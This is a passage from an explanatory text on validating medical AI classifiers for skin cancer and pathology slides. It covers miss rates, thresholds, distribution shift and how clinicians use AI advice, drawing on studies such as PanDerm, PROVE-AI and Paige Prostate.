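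Li and Yu then tested which limits on the error rate the data could support. The data supported a 5% limit for melanoma, with an upper bound of 4.88% from 302 cases. They did not support that limit for squamous cell carcinoma, because the upper bound was 21.6% even though the system made no mistakes on the 42 cases. The bound was that high partly because Li and Yu corrected for testing many candidate systems at once, but a single ordinary test with no mistakes on 42 cases would still give an upper bound of 6.9%, above the limit. A 1% limit for both cancers together would have required at least 1,015 cases without a mistake, and they had 344.

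The guarantee also doesn't limit how many healthy people the system will worry. A program that returned "benign or malignant" for everyone would always include the true answer. When Mehrtens and colleagues reduced the seven HAM10000 diagnoses to those two groups, most sets contained both, and such a set gives a clinician no information. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) reports that on four cancer tasks with several classes, the sets still contained the true answer for 79.7% of the cases where the top answer was wrong. The sets missed the true answer in the other fifth of those cases, and they help in the rest only if they are short enough to act on.

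Limiting the number of missed cancers also does not limit the risk that a cleared patient has cancer. Setting A misses three cancers among the 398 people it clears, a risk of 0.75%. If it missed three but cleared only 100 people, the risk would be 3%.

In one of the best-known uses of conformal prediction in pathology, Olsson and colleagues applied it to prostate biopsies in the 2022 paper *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*. Mehrtens and colleagues count this among the papers that treat a prediction as more trustworthy when its set contains only one answer. They say such predictions are usually more accurate, but only because the network was more confident, and that the conformal guarantee doesn't extend to that subset. Their objection seems right. The method can still help find doubtful slides, but the error rate among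 the accepted slides needs to be tested separately.

A hospital can run that test directly by picking a clearing threshold on one set of cases, applying it to another and counting the cancers among the cleared cases. To be 95% sure that fewer than one cleared patient in 200 has cancer, it needs 598 cleared cases with no cancers. Li and Yu also mention *conformal triage*, which chooses the high-risk and low-risk groups so that a guarantee of this kind holds.

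### Learning whom to ask

All of these rules send a case to a clinician when the network's prediction is uncertain, regardless of whether the clinician would do better. *Learning to defer* trains a model to weigh the network's uncertainty against the clinician's likely accuracy. Training requires examples that the clinicians have also diagnosed, so that the model can learn, for instance, that one of them is good at telling early melanoma from a mole and another often confuses the two. Madras and colleagues introduced the approach in 2018, and later researchers extended it to teams of experts.

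Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, compared four versions of it with a simpler rule based on conformal sets. If the set has one diagnosis, their program accepts it. If it has several, the case goes to the expert with the best record at telling those particular diagnoses apart. On HAM10000, with three kinds of network:

| | Accuracy | Share passed to an expert |
|---|---|---|
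| Network alone | 81–84% | 0% |
| Best expert alone | 81% | 100% |
| Best learned method | 89–90% | 7–15% |
| Conformal rule | 90–91% | 32–39% |

Combining the network with an expert beat either one alone, which is the main attraction of deferral. The learned method deferred to the expert far less often, but part of its lead came from 50 extra rounds of training, which raised the network's own accuracy by 4 to 5 points. It also used 8,000 pictures labelled by each expert, compared with 840 for the conformal rule. Few hospitals could ask each dermatologist, including every new one, to label that many.

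The experiment used nine simulated experts with accuracies from 14% to 80%. Their mistakes needn't fall on the lesions the network misclassifies, whereas real dermatologists and networks often get the same lesions wrong, so the gain in a clinic could be much smaller. The results also measure accuracy across seven diagnoses, with moles making up two-thirds of the cases, so they don't show whether deferral found more cancers.

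### Pictures unlike anything in training

A network trained on HAM10000 has no label for invasive squamous cell carcinoma. Given an image of one, it must divide all of its probability among wrong labels, and it may assign nearly all of it to a single label. Loh, Mustafa and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* that skin conditions too rare to train on may together be common.

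Detectors of unfamiliar images are meant to flag such cases before anyone relies on the answer. Some flag images that the network classifies with low confidence. Others measure how far the network's internal description of an image, a long list of numbers, lies from those of the training images. Developers typically set the cut-off so that 95% of familiar images pass.

At that setting, the full method in *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still accepted 38% of the pictures from unseen classes of colon tissue, and 56% and 74% of those from unseen classes in two skin collections. Unseen skin diseases are probably harder to detect because they look so much like the known ones.

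Detectors can also miss foreign objects in the picture. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained networks to separate malignant from benign lesions on pictures without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. They then tested whether 40 out-of-distribution detectors could flag pictures with ink or colour charts. Most detectors did worse when the object's colour was unlike that of skin lesions, the opposite of what one would expect. The detector that was best at spotting colour charts had an area under the curve of 0.96 to 0.97 on charts, but only 0.64 on green, purple or black ink.

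Purple ink lowered the networks' accuracy by 20 points, so detecting these pictures matters. Anthony and colleagues trace part of the problem to the way some detectors measure distance, which discounts features that vary a lot among ordinary training pictures, including those that respond to colour. Removing the most colour-sensitive features narrowed the gap for several detectors, but varying the colours during training didn't do so reliably. A clinic whose doctors draw on skin would do better to train a simple ink detector, or have the photographer wipe the ink off, than to rely on a general detector of unusual pictures.

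### Why confident misses get through

Suppose a melanoma looks so much like an ordinary mole that the network gives it a 0.2% probability of cancer, and 5,000 harmless moles get the same 0.2%. A rule that uses only this probability can't refer the melanoma to a clinician without also referring all 5,000 moles. The correction pipeline uses seven numbers instead of one, but it still treats two lesions with the same seven numbers alike.

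Good calibration doesn't prevent this. If a perfectly calibrated network rates 5,000 lesions at 0.2%, about ten of them are cancers, but the hospital can't tell which ones. Conformal prediction has the same limitation, although it makes the allowed miss rate explicit. The 5% of cancers that it is allowed to miss are the ones the network rated least suspicious.

An ensemble can help if its members make different mistakes, but networks trained on the same images tend to make the same ones. A detector of unfamiliar images helps only when the image is unusual, so it doesn't help with a melanoma that looks like a mole. The confidence-based methods can also miss unusual images. Anthony and colleagues cite earlier work in which foreign objects in medical images led to predictions as confident as those on normal images.

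Catching cancers that the classifier confidently rates as benign requires information that wasn't in its input, such as an older photograph of the lesion or another stain of the tissue. A clinic has to collect this information for lesions rated benign as well as for doubtful ones, because collecting it only for low-confidence predictions would miss these cancers.

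## Testing on other patients, cameras and laboratories

A threshold that catches 95% of cancers in one hospital can catch far fewer in another if the patients, cameras, stains or scanners differ. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the cases used to build and tune a classifier and the cases it later classifies. Some shifts only raise or lower the classifier's scores, and a new threshold corrects for them. Others make cancers harder to tell from benign lesions, so a lower threshold can restore sensitivity only by causing more false alarms.

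### What a new threshold can repair

The table shows estimates of how three kinds of shift would affect setting B from the earlier examples (90% sensitivity, 70% specificity) at a new clinic that also has 60 cancers per 1,000 referrals. The estimates are again based on the assumption that scores follow bell curves. In the second and third rows, scores drop by half a standard deviation.

| Change at the new clinic | Missed cancers and false alarms, old threshold | The same, threshold reset to 90% sensitivity |
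|---|---|---|
| None | 6 and 282 | 6 and 282 |
| Every lesion scores lower | 13 and 144 | 6 and 282 |
| Only the cancers score lower | 13 and 282 | 6 and 461 |
| One cancer in ten is a type that the network scores like a benign lesion | 10 and 282 | 6 and 414 |

A camera that makes all skin look paler might cause the first kind of shift. Resetting the threshold undoes it completely, because the classifier still ranks the lesions in the same order of suspicion. The second kind could come from blurred pictures, which hide the fine structures that distinguish a melanoma, or from patients who come in earlier, with smaller cancers. Resetting the threshold after this kind of shift causes 179 extra false alarms. In the last row, resetting restores the overall sensitivity, but the classifier still misses more than half of the unfamiliar cancers.

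The first shift is also the easiest to notice. The clinic would flag about 191 people per 1,000 instead of 336, and somebody would probably ask why. With either of the other two shifts, it would flag about 330, so the only sign of trouble would be cancers found later in patients it had cleared.

If prevalence is the only thing that changes, sensitivity stays the same and the correction described earlier fixes the predicted probabilities. But a clinic with more cancer usually sees a different mix of cancers too, so sensitivity can change and the correction may not be enough.

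Image quality and patients also change together. Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, pooled published tests and found an average AUC of 0.90 in specialist clinics, 0.85 in community care and 0.81 for smartphone pictures. These were different classifiers tested on different patients, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the drop came from the cameras. Whatever the cause, changing the threshold can't reverse a drop in AUC.

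### PanDerm against 652 physicians

Julien Anriot, Luc Thomas and colleagues ran one of the largest recent tests on difficult skin cases, published in *JAMA Dermatology* in June 2026. Each of its 1,117 cases had a patient history, an ordinary photograph and a dermoscopic picture. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) reports that the collection deliberately kept uncommon lesions and the uneven picture quality of routine practice. Thomas says in HMP Global Learning Network's *Experienced Dermatologists Continue to Outperform Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* that his team considered earlier contests with AI unfair to people. Their test included rare tumours such as Merkel cell carcinoma, an aggressive skin cancer, as well as melanomas and moles.

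The best program was PanDerm, a *foundation model*, meaning a large network trained on a large, varied collection of images before it is adapted to a particular task. It chose the correct diagnosis from nine options in 72.2% of cases. Physicians with more than ten years of dermoscopy experience were right in 74.2% of cases, those with less than a year in 59.1%, and an older kind of network in 56.7%.

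On the question of benign or malignant, PanDerm had a specificity of 94% and a balanced accuracy of 0.82, as reported in McNulty (2026), in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*. Those two figures imply a sensitivity of

$$2 \times 0.82 - 0.94 = 0.70$$

or about 70%. PanDerm therefore missed roughly three malignant lesions in ten. The same sum for the physicians, with a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and a specificity of 65%, gives an average sensitivity of about 65%. So PanDerm seems to have beaten the average physician on both kinds of mistake, although the most experienced readers had the best sensitivity of all.

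Much of PanDerm's miss rate seems to come from where its threshold was set. At the same error rates, it would miss 18 cancers in 1,000 urgent referrals and raise only 56 false alarms, a strange balance for a cancer test. Given its AUC of 0.91 and the bell-curve assumption, a threshold low enough to catch 90% of cancers would leave six misses and raise roughly 200 to 250 false alarms, or 12 to 17 more for each extra cancer found. A clinic with a cost ratio of 20 should accept that trade. The experts' lead in sensitivity would mean more if they and PanDerm had been compared at equal specificity.

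The threshold may not explain all the misses. Anriot and colleagues noticed that many of the malignant lesions missed by both versions of PanDerm were *acral*, meaning on the palms, the soles or around the nails. They suspect that public training collections contain too few acral melanomas. If so, these cancers are like the ones in the last row of the table, and PanDerm needs training on more pictures of them.

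The other version of PanDerm also received the ordinary photographs and the patient's details, but accuracy across the nine diagnoses dropped from 72.2% to 66.3%. The researchers think this is probably because PanDerm had trained on close-up photographs, while the test photographs were taken from further away and showed more of the lesion's surroundings. This version cleared 97% of benign lesions, more than the first, so a hospital that judged it by specificity alone would have concluded that adding the photographs helped.

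### General-purpose models

Many people now show a mole to a chatbot instead of a specialised classifier. Magnus Lynch, a dermatologist, tested two of the strongest general-purpose models on 200 biopsied lesions, each with an ordinary photograph and a dermoscopic one. Lynch (2026), in *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, compared them with Inception v3, a small network from 2015 that he had trained further on 68,011 skin pictures. All three chose among six diagnoses, and the table counts the lesions they named correctly:

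| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, of 30 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Basal cell carcinoma, of 25 | 25 | 18 | 24 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma, of 25 | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Actinic keratosis, of 20 | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Mole, of 50 | 16 | 33 | 37 |
| Seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless warty growth, of 50 | 13 | 6 | 26 |
| All, of 200 | 84 | 85 | 125 |

Whether a lesion is removed matters more to the patient than which diagnosis it is given, so Lynch also asked the two general-purpose models whether each lesion could safely be discharged with no treatment, biopsy or follow-up. Both would have discharged an early invasive melanoma on an ear, which they misclassified as a seborrhoeic keratosis but the small network recognised.

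The diagnoses suggest that the ranking could change if the programs were compared by how many melanomas they called benign. The small network misdiagnosed 17 of the 30 melanomas, calling eight of them moles and six seborrhoeic keratoses. Both are benign, so a clinic that acted on its top answer would send home 14 of the 30 patients with melanoma. GPT-6 Astra recognised the fewest melanomas, naming only eight correctly. It called another 14 basal cell carcinoma, which is the wrong cancer but would still normally lead to a biopsy or treatment. That leaves at most eight that it could have called benign, which may well be the fewest of any program.

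This came with false alarms. GPT-6 Astra's most frequent answer was basal cell carcinoma, which it gave for 75 lesions although only 25 had it, and at least 13 of those 75 must have been benign. The small network returns scores, so a clinic could set a threshold for it instead of acting on its top answer.

This is a small test by one person, with one prompt and default settings. The overall gap of 40 lesions is too large to be explained by chance, but the gap between 8 and 13 melanomas could be chance. Lynch removed every picture of the test lesions and their patients from the small network's training data. The network may still have had an advantage, because the test lesions and the training pictures both came through the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) and may share cameras and clinics. The test doesn't show how the network would do in a hospital that has never contributed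 a picture to ISIC.

Older general-purpose models made the opposite kind of mistake. *From ABCD to AI* (Andrei, Nodiți-Cuc and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4 on ordinary close-up photographs of 50 malignant and 50 benign lesions. Sensitivity was 48% for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 and 52% for Grok 4, with specificities of 82% to 94%. All three models missed the same 20 cancers. If their mistakes had been independent, only six or seven cancers would have been missed by all three, so asking a second chatbot gives much less protection than it seems to. When Gemini 3 missed a cancer, its average reported confidence that the lesion was benign was 85%, almost the same as the 86% it reported when it was right.

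*Validation of a Dermatology-Focused Multimodal Large Language Model* tested DermFlow, a specialised system, on 68 biopsied pigmented lesions and reports a sensitivity of 93.9% and a specificity of 89.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, an older general-purpose model that saw the pictures without the patients' histories, had 81.6% and 52.6%. These percentages are consistent with 49 malignant and 19 benign lesions, which would make 63 correct answers for DermFlow and 50 for Claude. Those totals match the number of cases in which the right diagnosis appeared anywhere in each system's list, so the study probably counted any such case as correct. DermFlow's first choice was right only 47.1% of the time. Under that scoring, a melanoma listed third after two harmless diagnoses would count as found, although a patient reading the list might not conclude that the lesion was malignant.

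### Darker skin

Dermatologists often describe skin colour with the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I, very pale skin that always burns, to type VI, the darkest. The best-known evidence that classifiers do worse on dark skin comes from Diverse Dermatology Images, a set of 656 photographs of biopsied lesions that Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues at Stanford released in 2022. The set has about as many pictures of types V and VI as of types I and II, with roughly 50 malignant lesions in each group.

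The network DeepDerm flagged 69% of the cancers on the lightest skin and 23% of those on the darkest. Another network, ModelDerm, flagged 41% and 12%. A lower threshold would have raised all four numbers. But DeepDerm's AUC on the darkest skin was about 0.50, no better than guessing, so flagging more lesions there would have found more cancers only in proportion to the number of lesions flagged. Training on some of these photographs closed the gap, so they contained enough information to find the cancers, but the networks hadn't learned to use it.

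The difference is smaller in newer classifiers, but it remains. In the six studies that Tjiu and Lu could compare, the average AUC was 0.89 for types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI. On the bell-curve assumption, a threshold that catches 90% of cancers on lighter skin has a specificity of about 67%. At the same specificity, the classifier would miss about 20% of cancers on darker skin, twice the rate on lighter skin. A separate threshold for darker skin could raise sensitivity to 90%, but it would flag about half of the benign lesions instead of a third.

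PanDerm's test on realistic cases doesn't show whether the strongest models still have this gap, because most of its patients were of European origin and few had dark skin. PanDerm's developers were still planning standard tests across patient groups, according to Monash University's *Giving doctors an AI-powered head start on skin cancer*. PanDerm also tended to miss acral melanomas, which grow on the palms, on the soles or under the nails. Melanoma is much rarer in people with dark skin, but when they get it, it's often in one of these places. A hospital could therefore get excellent results on hundreds of moles from dark-skinned patients' arms and backs and still learn little about the melanomas these patients are most likely to have.

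Testing also takes longer for patient groups with few cancers. If one in 20 of a clinic's cancers occurs in a patient with dark skin, its first 200 cancers will include only about ten from these patients. The clinic can measure their false-alarm rate within weeks, but ten cancers are too few to measure sensitivity reliably, so it will have to pool cases with other hospitals.

### Lesions that training never included

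The ISIC challenge of 2019 measured what happens when a classifier meets a diagnosis it has never seen. The organisers gave contestants 25,331 training pictures in eight classes, then added lesions from outside those classes to the test. Teams submitted 129 sets of predictions. The best had a balanced accuracy of 82.0% on test pictures from HAM10000 and only 58.8% on pictures from a Barcelona hospital, which the organisers had chosen to be closer to everyday practice. (Balanced accuracy here means the average share of correct answers across the diagnoses.)

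On lesions from unfamiliar classes, the programs correctly answered "none of the above" 6% of the time. Expert dermatologists did so 26% of the time, which is also poor. The 25 best entries called 47% of these lesions malignant, and the organisers worried about the needless biopsies this would cause. Missed cancers are a bigger worry for a cancer clinic. If the programs called unfamiliar cancers malignant only as often as unfamiliar lesions in general, they would miss about half of them.

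A new threshold does little for such lesions, because their scores don't reliably reflect how dangerous they are. Detectors of unfamiliar images help somewhat but, as described earlier, miss many skin diseases that were absent from the training data. A simpler protection is a list of lesions that the classifier may not judge. A nurse can see that a lesion is under a nail, or is a fast-growing pink lump with no pigment, and send the patient straight to a dermatologist.

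### Slides from another laboratory

Two laboratories can cut the same tumour into slices of different thickness, stain them for different times and scan them on machines that render pink and purple differently. A pathologist adjusts to the resulting colour differences within a few slides, but a network may use them to classify the tissue.

Suppose 90% of the cancerous training slides came from hospital A and 90% of the benign ones from hospital B. A network that labelled a slide cancerous whenever it had hospital A's colours would have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on a test set with the same mixture, but it would miss every cancer from hospital B. This failure does not show up in the overall figures, so developers need to report sensitivity for each hospital separately.

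PathoROB, a benchmark released in 2025, measures how strongly pathology foundation models pick up such differences. These models turn each patch into a long list of numbers, and developers train small classifiers on the lists. One of PathoROB's measures, the *robustness index*, takes a patch and looks at the patches whose lists are most similar. It counts the neighbours that show the same kind of tissue from a different hospital (S) and those that show a different kind of tissue from the same hospital (D). Added up over all patches, the index is

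$$\frac{S}{S+D}$$

An index of 1 means that tissue type determines which patches the model represents as similar, and 0 means that the hospital does. The researchers tested 20 foundation models on tissue from 34 medical centres, and all scored below 1, some much further below than others. They also found that the lower-scoring models led to serious diagnostic errors in the classifiers built on them. Correcting the models' lists of numbers afterwards reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

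The index is most useful for choosing which foundation model to build on. It isn't an error rate, so a hospital can't use it to calculate how many cancers would be missed. If the hospital's influence shifts every score by the same amount, a separate threshold for each scanner will correct for it. A laboratory with two scanners would then need two thresholds, because a single threshold tuned on their pooled slides would be wrong for both.

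Moving a classifier to new hospitals can increase false alarms without increasing misses. In the PANDA challenge on prostate biopsies, researchers tested the leading programs on slides from American and European hospitals that had supplied no training data. Sensitivity stayed at around 98%, but specificity fell from about 93% on slides from the original hospitals to between roughly 75% and 85%. If a pathologist reads every flagged slide, the drop means more work but hardly any more danger. The hospital could raise the threshold to recover some specificity, but would then need to check again for missed tumours.

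Programs are more likely to miss small and rare tumours. CAMELYON17, a contest to find breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, used slides from five Dutch hospitals. Every entry detected fewer than 40% of the smallest deposits, which are single cancer cells or tiny clusters. The programs date from 2017 and newer ones are probably better. But a blurrier scanner would harm the detection of a few cells long before it affected the detection of a tumour that fills half the slide, so a new laboratory should test the detection of small tumours separately.

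One of the broadest tests on rare tumours is that of Virchow, a foundation model that the company Paige and its partners described in 2024. A single cancer detector built on it had an AUC of 0.95 over all the specimens tested and 0.937 over the rare cancers among them, but only 0.841 for bone cancers. On the bell-curve assumption, a threshold that caught 95% of cancers overall would catch only about 77% of bone cancers at the same specificity. To catch 95% of bone cancers, the detector would have to flag well over half of the benign bone specimens.

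### The order of checks for a new site

A hospital can run the quickest checks before the classifier affects any patient's care. Counting missed cancers takes longer, so it can wait until the results of the other checks look acceptable.

1. **Compare the patients.** The hospital lists its cancers, skin types, body sites and equipment beside those in the developer's test. Groups that the test hardly covered, such as patients with lesions on the soles, go to a clinician until there is evidence.

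2. **Take the same picture twice.** Staff photograph 50 or 100 lesions with both the old and the new camera, or scan the same slides on both scanners. Nobody has to wait for a diagnosis, because any difference in score must come from the equipment. If the scores all move by about the same amount, a new threshold is enough. If they scatter widely, the hospital needs better pictures or a retrained classifier.

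3. **Count the flags.** The classifier runs silently on several hundred consecutive patients while doctors work as usual. If setting B should flag 34% of patients, then 400 patients should give a share between about 29% and 38%. A result outside that range means that the scores or the patients differ from what the hospital expected.

4. **Estimate specificity.** Han, Cho and colleagues, in *Planet-wide performance of a skin disease AI algorithm validated in Korea*, found a shortcut for places where cancer is rare. They measured specificity on about 1.7 million requests to a public web app by counting every flag as a false alarm. If ten of 1,000 users have cancer and the classifier flags nine of them along with 100 others, this method gives a specificity of 89.1% instead of the true 89.9%. They took sensitivity from hospital pictures instead. A hospital shouldn't borrow that half of the method,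 because sensitivity is the figure most likely to be worse on its own patients' pictures.

5. **Look for a large drop in sensitivity.** The first 50 local cancers are enough for this. If the true sensitivity is 95%, six or more misses would occur only about 4% of the time, so at six the hospital should stop and find out why. If sensitivity had dropped to 78%, as in the first example, this rule would catch it about 97% of the time.

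6. **Confirm the threshold.** Suppose the hospital wants to be 95% sure that sensitivity is above 90%. With 200 cancers, it can accept up to 12 misses. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 95% would pass that test about four times in five. With only 100 cancers it would fail more often than not, even though nothing was wrong with it.

At 6% prevalence, a hospital needs about 3,300 referrals to collect 200 cancers. It can save time by running the classifier on stored pictures of past cancers, if the same cameras or scanners took them. Verification bias will probably make the classifier look somewhat better in this test than it is, so the hospital still has to follow up patients whose lesions looked harmless to everyone.

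The 200 cancers also give only one overall figure. To be 95% sure that the classifier misses fewer than one melanoma in 20, the hospital needs to test it on 59 melanomas with no misses, or 93 with one miss. If the hospital changes the threshold because of the results, it has to test the new threshold on different cancers. If it changes the camera, stain or software version, it has to go back to the second check.

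## Having clinicians work with the classifier

Most hospitals that adopt a classifier will show its answer to a clinician, who can overrule it. The clinician corrects the classifier's mistakes only by recognising the cancers it misses and sticking to that judgment when it disagrees. In most trials, clinicians who used a classifier missed fewer cancers than clinicians alone. But wrong advice also led some of them to abandon a correct diagnosis.

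### Two readers who each miss 10%

Suppose a dermatologist and a classifier each miss 10% of cancers, and the clinic biopsies any lesion that either one flags. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%, of cancers.

Some melanomas look harmless to everyone, though. Suppose one cancer in ten is like that, and each reader misses 82% of these and 2% of the others. Each still misses 10% overall, but the share that both miss is

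$$0.1 \times 0.82^2 + 0.9 \times 0.02^2 \approx 6.8\%$$

The second reader then removes about a third of the misses instead of nine-tenths. Acting on either reader's suspicion also adds false alarms. If each independently clears 70% of benign lesions, the pair clears only 49%. As with retraining, a fair test compares the pair with the classifier alone at the same number of false alarms.

In most clinics, the clinician is free to ignore the classifier. Let m be the share of cancers that the clinician would miss unaided, r the share of those misses that the clinician corrects after seeing the advice, and h the share of the other cancers that the clinician clears after seeing it. Then

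$$\text{share missed} = m(1-r) + (1-m)h$$

With m = 10%, r = 50% and h = 1%, the clinician and classifier together miss 5.9% of cancers. Clinicians find 90% of cancers unaided, so h applies to nine times as many patients as r. If h reached 5.6%, the advice would cause as many misses as it corrected.

A study that reports only sensitivity with and without the classifier's help gives the net effect but not r or h. A hospital needs both, because it may be able to lower h by changing who reads first or what the screen shows.

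### What dermatologists did with a melanoma score

Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis*, describe the PROVE-AI study, which tested a classifier on 603 lesions that dermatologists in New York and New Jersey had already decided to biopsy. Of these, 95 were melanomas. The researchers had fixed the threshold beforehand at a level that caught 95% of melanomas in an earlier test set. The classifier caught 92 of the 95, or 96.8%, and cleared 190 of the other 508 lesions, or 37.4%. (Its 318 false alarms include 22 basal and squamous cell carcinomas, which did need treatment.)

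Each dermatologist first estimated the chance of melanoma. A web page then showed the classifier's score beside the scores of earlier melanomas and benign lesions, with a heat map of the suspicious areas. The dermatologist gave a new estimate and said what they would do if the plan could still change, but every patient had the biopsy regardless.

Seeing the classifier's score improved the dermatologists' ranking of the lesions, raising their AUC from 0.780 to 0.816, although the classifier alone reached 0.857. Their average estimate of the probability of melanoma rose from 20% to 24%, further from the 16% of lesions that were melanomas.

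The dermatologists in this study had already chosen to biopsy every lesion, so the score could spare patients a biopsy but could not catch a melanoma the dermatologists had missed. After seeing the score, they would have skipped the biopsy for 4 of the 95 melanomas and 171 of the 508 other lesions, or about 43 biopsies spared per melanoma missed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost ratio a clinic chooses within the range of 20 to 100.

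The published counts also show where the four misses came from:

| Classifier's answer | Dermatologist would biopsy | Dermatologist would not |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 386 lesions, 89 melanomas | 24 lesions, 3 melanomas |
| Cleared | 42 lesions, 2 melanomas | 151 lesions, 1 melanoma |

When the dermatologists agreed with the classifier that a lesion was harmless, they avoided 150 biopsies and missed one melanoma. When they judged a lesion harmless after the classifier had flagged it, they avoided only 21 biopsies and missed three melanomas. When they judged a lesion suspicious after the classifier had called it harmless, they found two melanomas with 40 extra biopsies.

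All four missed melanomas were invasive and came from one dermatologist, who had enrolled 26 melanomas. For two of the four, this dermatologist would have ordered another test instead of routine follow-up. A second dermatologist spared 141 biopsies without missing any of 23 melanomas, and a third would still have biopsied everything. Three overruled flags are weak evidence for a rule, but a clinic could reasonably let dermatologists add biopsies freely and ask them to get a second opinion before dismissing a flag.

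### How little is known about assisted dermatologists

Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, pooled 11 studies that had collected their cases and diagnoses in live clinics:

| Who made the diagnosis | Studies | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists alone | 9 | 78.6% | 75.3% |
| AI alone | 5 | 80.9% | 75.6% |
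| Dermatologists with AI | 1 | 91.9% | 83.7% |

The values in the first two rows are too close to tell apart. Sensitivity ranged from 42% to 97% among the dermatologists and from 16% to 100% among the programs, so we can infer little about any particular clinic from the averages.

The apparent jump in the last row comes from a single study with 38 melanomas and 190 other lesions. Without help, the dermatologists in that study had a sensitivity of 84.2%, already above the pooled average, and a specificity of 72.1%. With help, they raised about 22 fewer false alarms, but it is less certain how many more melanomas they found. The reported sensitivity of 91.9% means about three more, while the reported overall accuracy of 86.4% fits only if they found all 38, which would be six more.

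Nine of the 11 studies included only lesions that were pigmented or already under suspicion, so they can't show whether a classifier would flag a melanoma that the dermatologist had overlooked.

Experiments with stored images are more common. In one, dermatologists made more correct diagnoses with advice from the reward-trained network of Barata and colleagues. Pham and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 12 studies with 67,700 diagnoses, which found that AI support raised both sensitivity and specificity, especially for clinicians who weren't dermatologists. So family doctors may have the most to gain, although they are also the least able to spot a wrong answer.

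### Paige Prostate and its successor

In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Paige Prostate, a program that marks the most suspicious spot on a prostate biopsy slide. The FDA's decision summary, reposted by Innolitics, reports a study of 16 pathologists who each read 171 cancerous and 356 benign slides. They recorded a diagnosis for each slide, then saw the program's answer and could change their diagnosis.

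On average, a pathologist called 18 of the 171 cancers benign before seeing the classifier's answer and about five afterwards, which raised sensitivity from 89.5% to 96.8%. Specificity rose from 88.4% to 89.5%, which could be chance. *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology* reports nearly the same rise in sensitivity, from 88.7% to 96.6%, for the full set of 610 biopsies read by 18 pathologists.

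These figures count a slide as positive if the pathologist diagnosed cancer or deferred the decision to get another stain, more slices or a colleague's opinion. Of the about 13 additional cancers that each pathologist caught with the classifier, they diagnosed fewer than three as cancer and deferred the rest. The extra work was small, since total deferrals rose only from about 57 to 60 per 527 slides.

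The 7.3-point gain probably overstates the benefit to patients. Nearly half the cancers measured half a millimetre or less, and the pathologists couldn't order stains before answering. The FDA expected a substantially lower gain per patient, because a man usually has 12 to 14 biopsy cores, often with cancer in several. The pathologists also looked at every slide twice in a row, so some might have found a few of the tumours on the second look without help.

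Galen Second Read, which the FDA cleared in January 2025, checks only biopsies that a pathologist has already called benign. Its maker's summary reports results for 12 pathologists. Unaided, they missed cancer in 113 of 1,187 readings. After reviewing the program's flags, they corrected 41 of those misses but also changed 36 of 1,027 correct benign readings into false alarms.

That is less than one false alarm for each missed cancer found, but about half the slides in this test had cancer. If one in 100 slides that pathologists clear contains cancer, the same rates give about ten false alarms for each missed cancer found. An extra stain can resolve many of these false alarms, so the extra check still looks worthwhile.

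Pathologists differed widely in how they used the flags. One recovered eight of nine missed cancers and raised 11 false alarms. Two others recovered none of their 11 missed cancers. In a separate test without pathologists, the program flagged 81% of the slides with missed cancers, whereas pathologists had recovered 36%. The slides were different, but the gap suggests that pathologists dismissed many correct flags. They may have had reason to be sceptical, because the program also flagged at least one slide for 53% of the men without cancer.

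### Slide readers in working hospitals

Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026), in *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, followed the introduction of Paige Prostate at three English hospitals. For 386 patients at two of them, pathologists locked in their report before seeing the program's result, and another pathologist helped settle important disagreements.

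The final report changed for 21 patients (5.4%), and the change could have affected treatment for five patients (1.3%). Nineteen of the changes revised the grade of a known cancer. Only two patients moved out of the benign group, one to a low-grade cancer and one to a suspicious finding short of cancer. These results required second opinions on 142 cases, selected by the study's rules.

Later, pathologists at all three hospitals could open the program's answer whenever they liked. The odds that a case needed extra stains were half to two-thirds lower than before the program arrived, and one hospital issued reports 30 hours sooner. The share of men with a cancer diagnosis didn't change significantly. But the final report also served as the reference standard, so a tumour that both the pathologist and the program missed would have counted as benign.

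*Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024) reports a Dutch trial that had a better check for missed tumours. The trial tested a program that helps pathologists find breast cancer metastases in lymph nodes. The laboratory at the hospital in Utrecht applies a special stain to every node that looks clear, which reveals tumours the pathologist missed on the ordinary slides. The researchers alternated two weeks with the program and two weeks without it, for 190 specimens in all.

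| Size of the deposit | Missed without AI | Missed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm or more | 1 of 13 | 0 of 4 |
| Smaller, but more than isolated cells | 7 of 14 | 2 of 10 |
| Isolated tumour cells | 7 of 7 | 8 of 11 |

Pathologists raised no false alarms in either group. They missed fewer tumours with the program, but the numbers are small enough for chance to explain the difference. In 27 timed readings, they took 3 minutes 41 seconds per specimen with the program and 6 minutes 4 seconds without it. With the program, they also needed the special stain less often to find a tumour. *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology* describes a similar reduction in CONFIDENT-P, a study of prostate biopsies.

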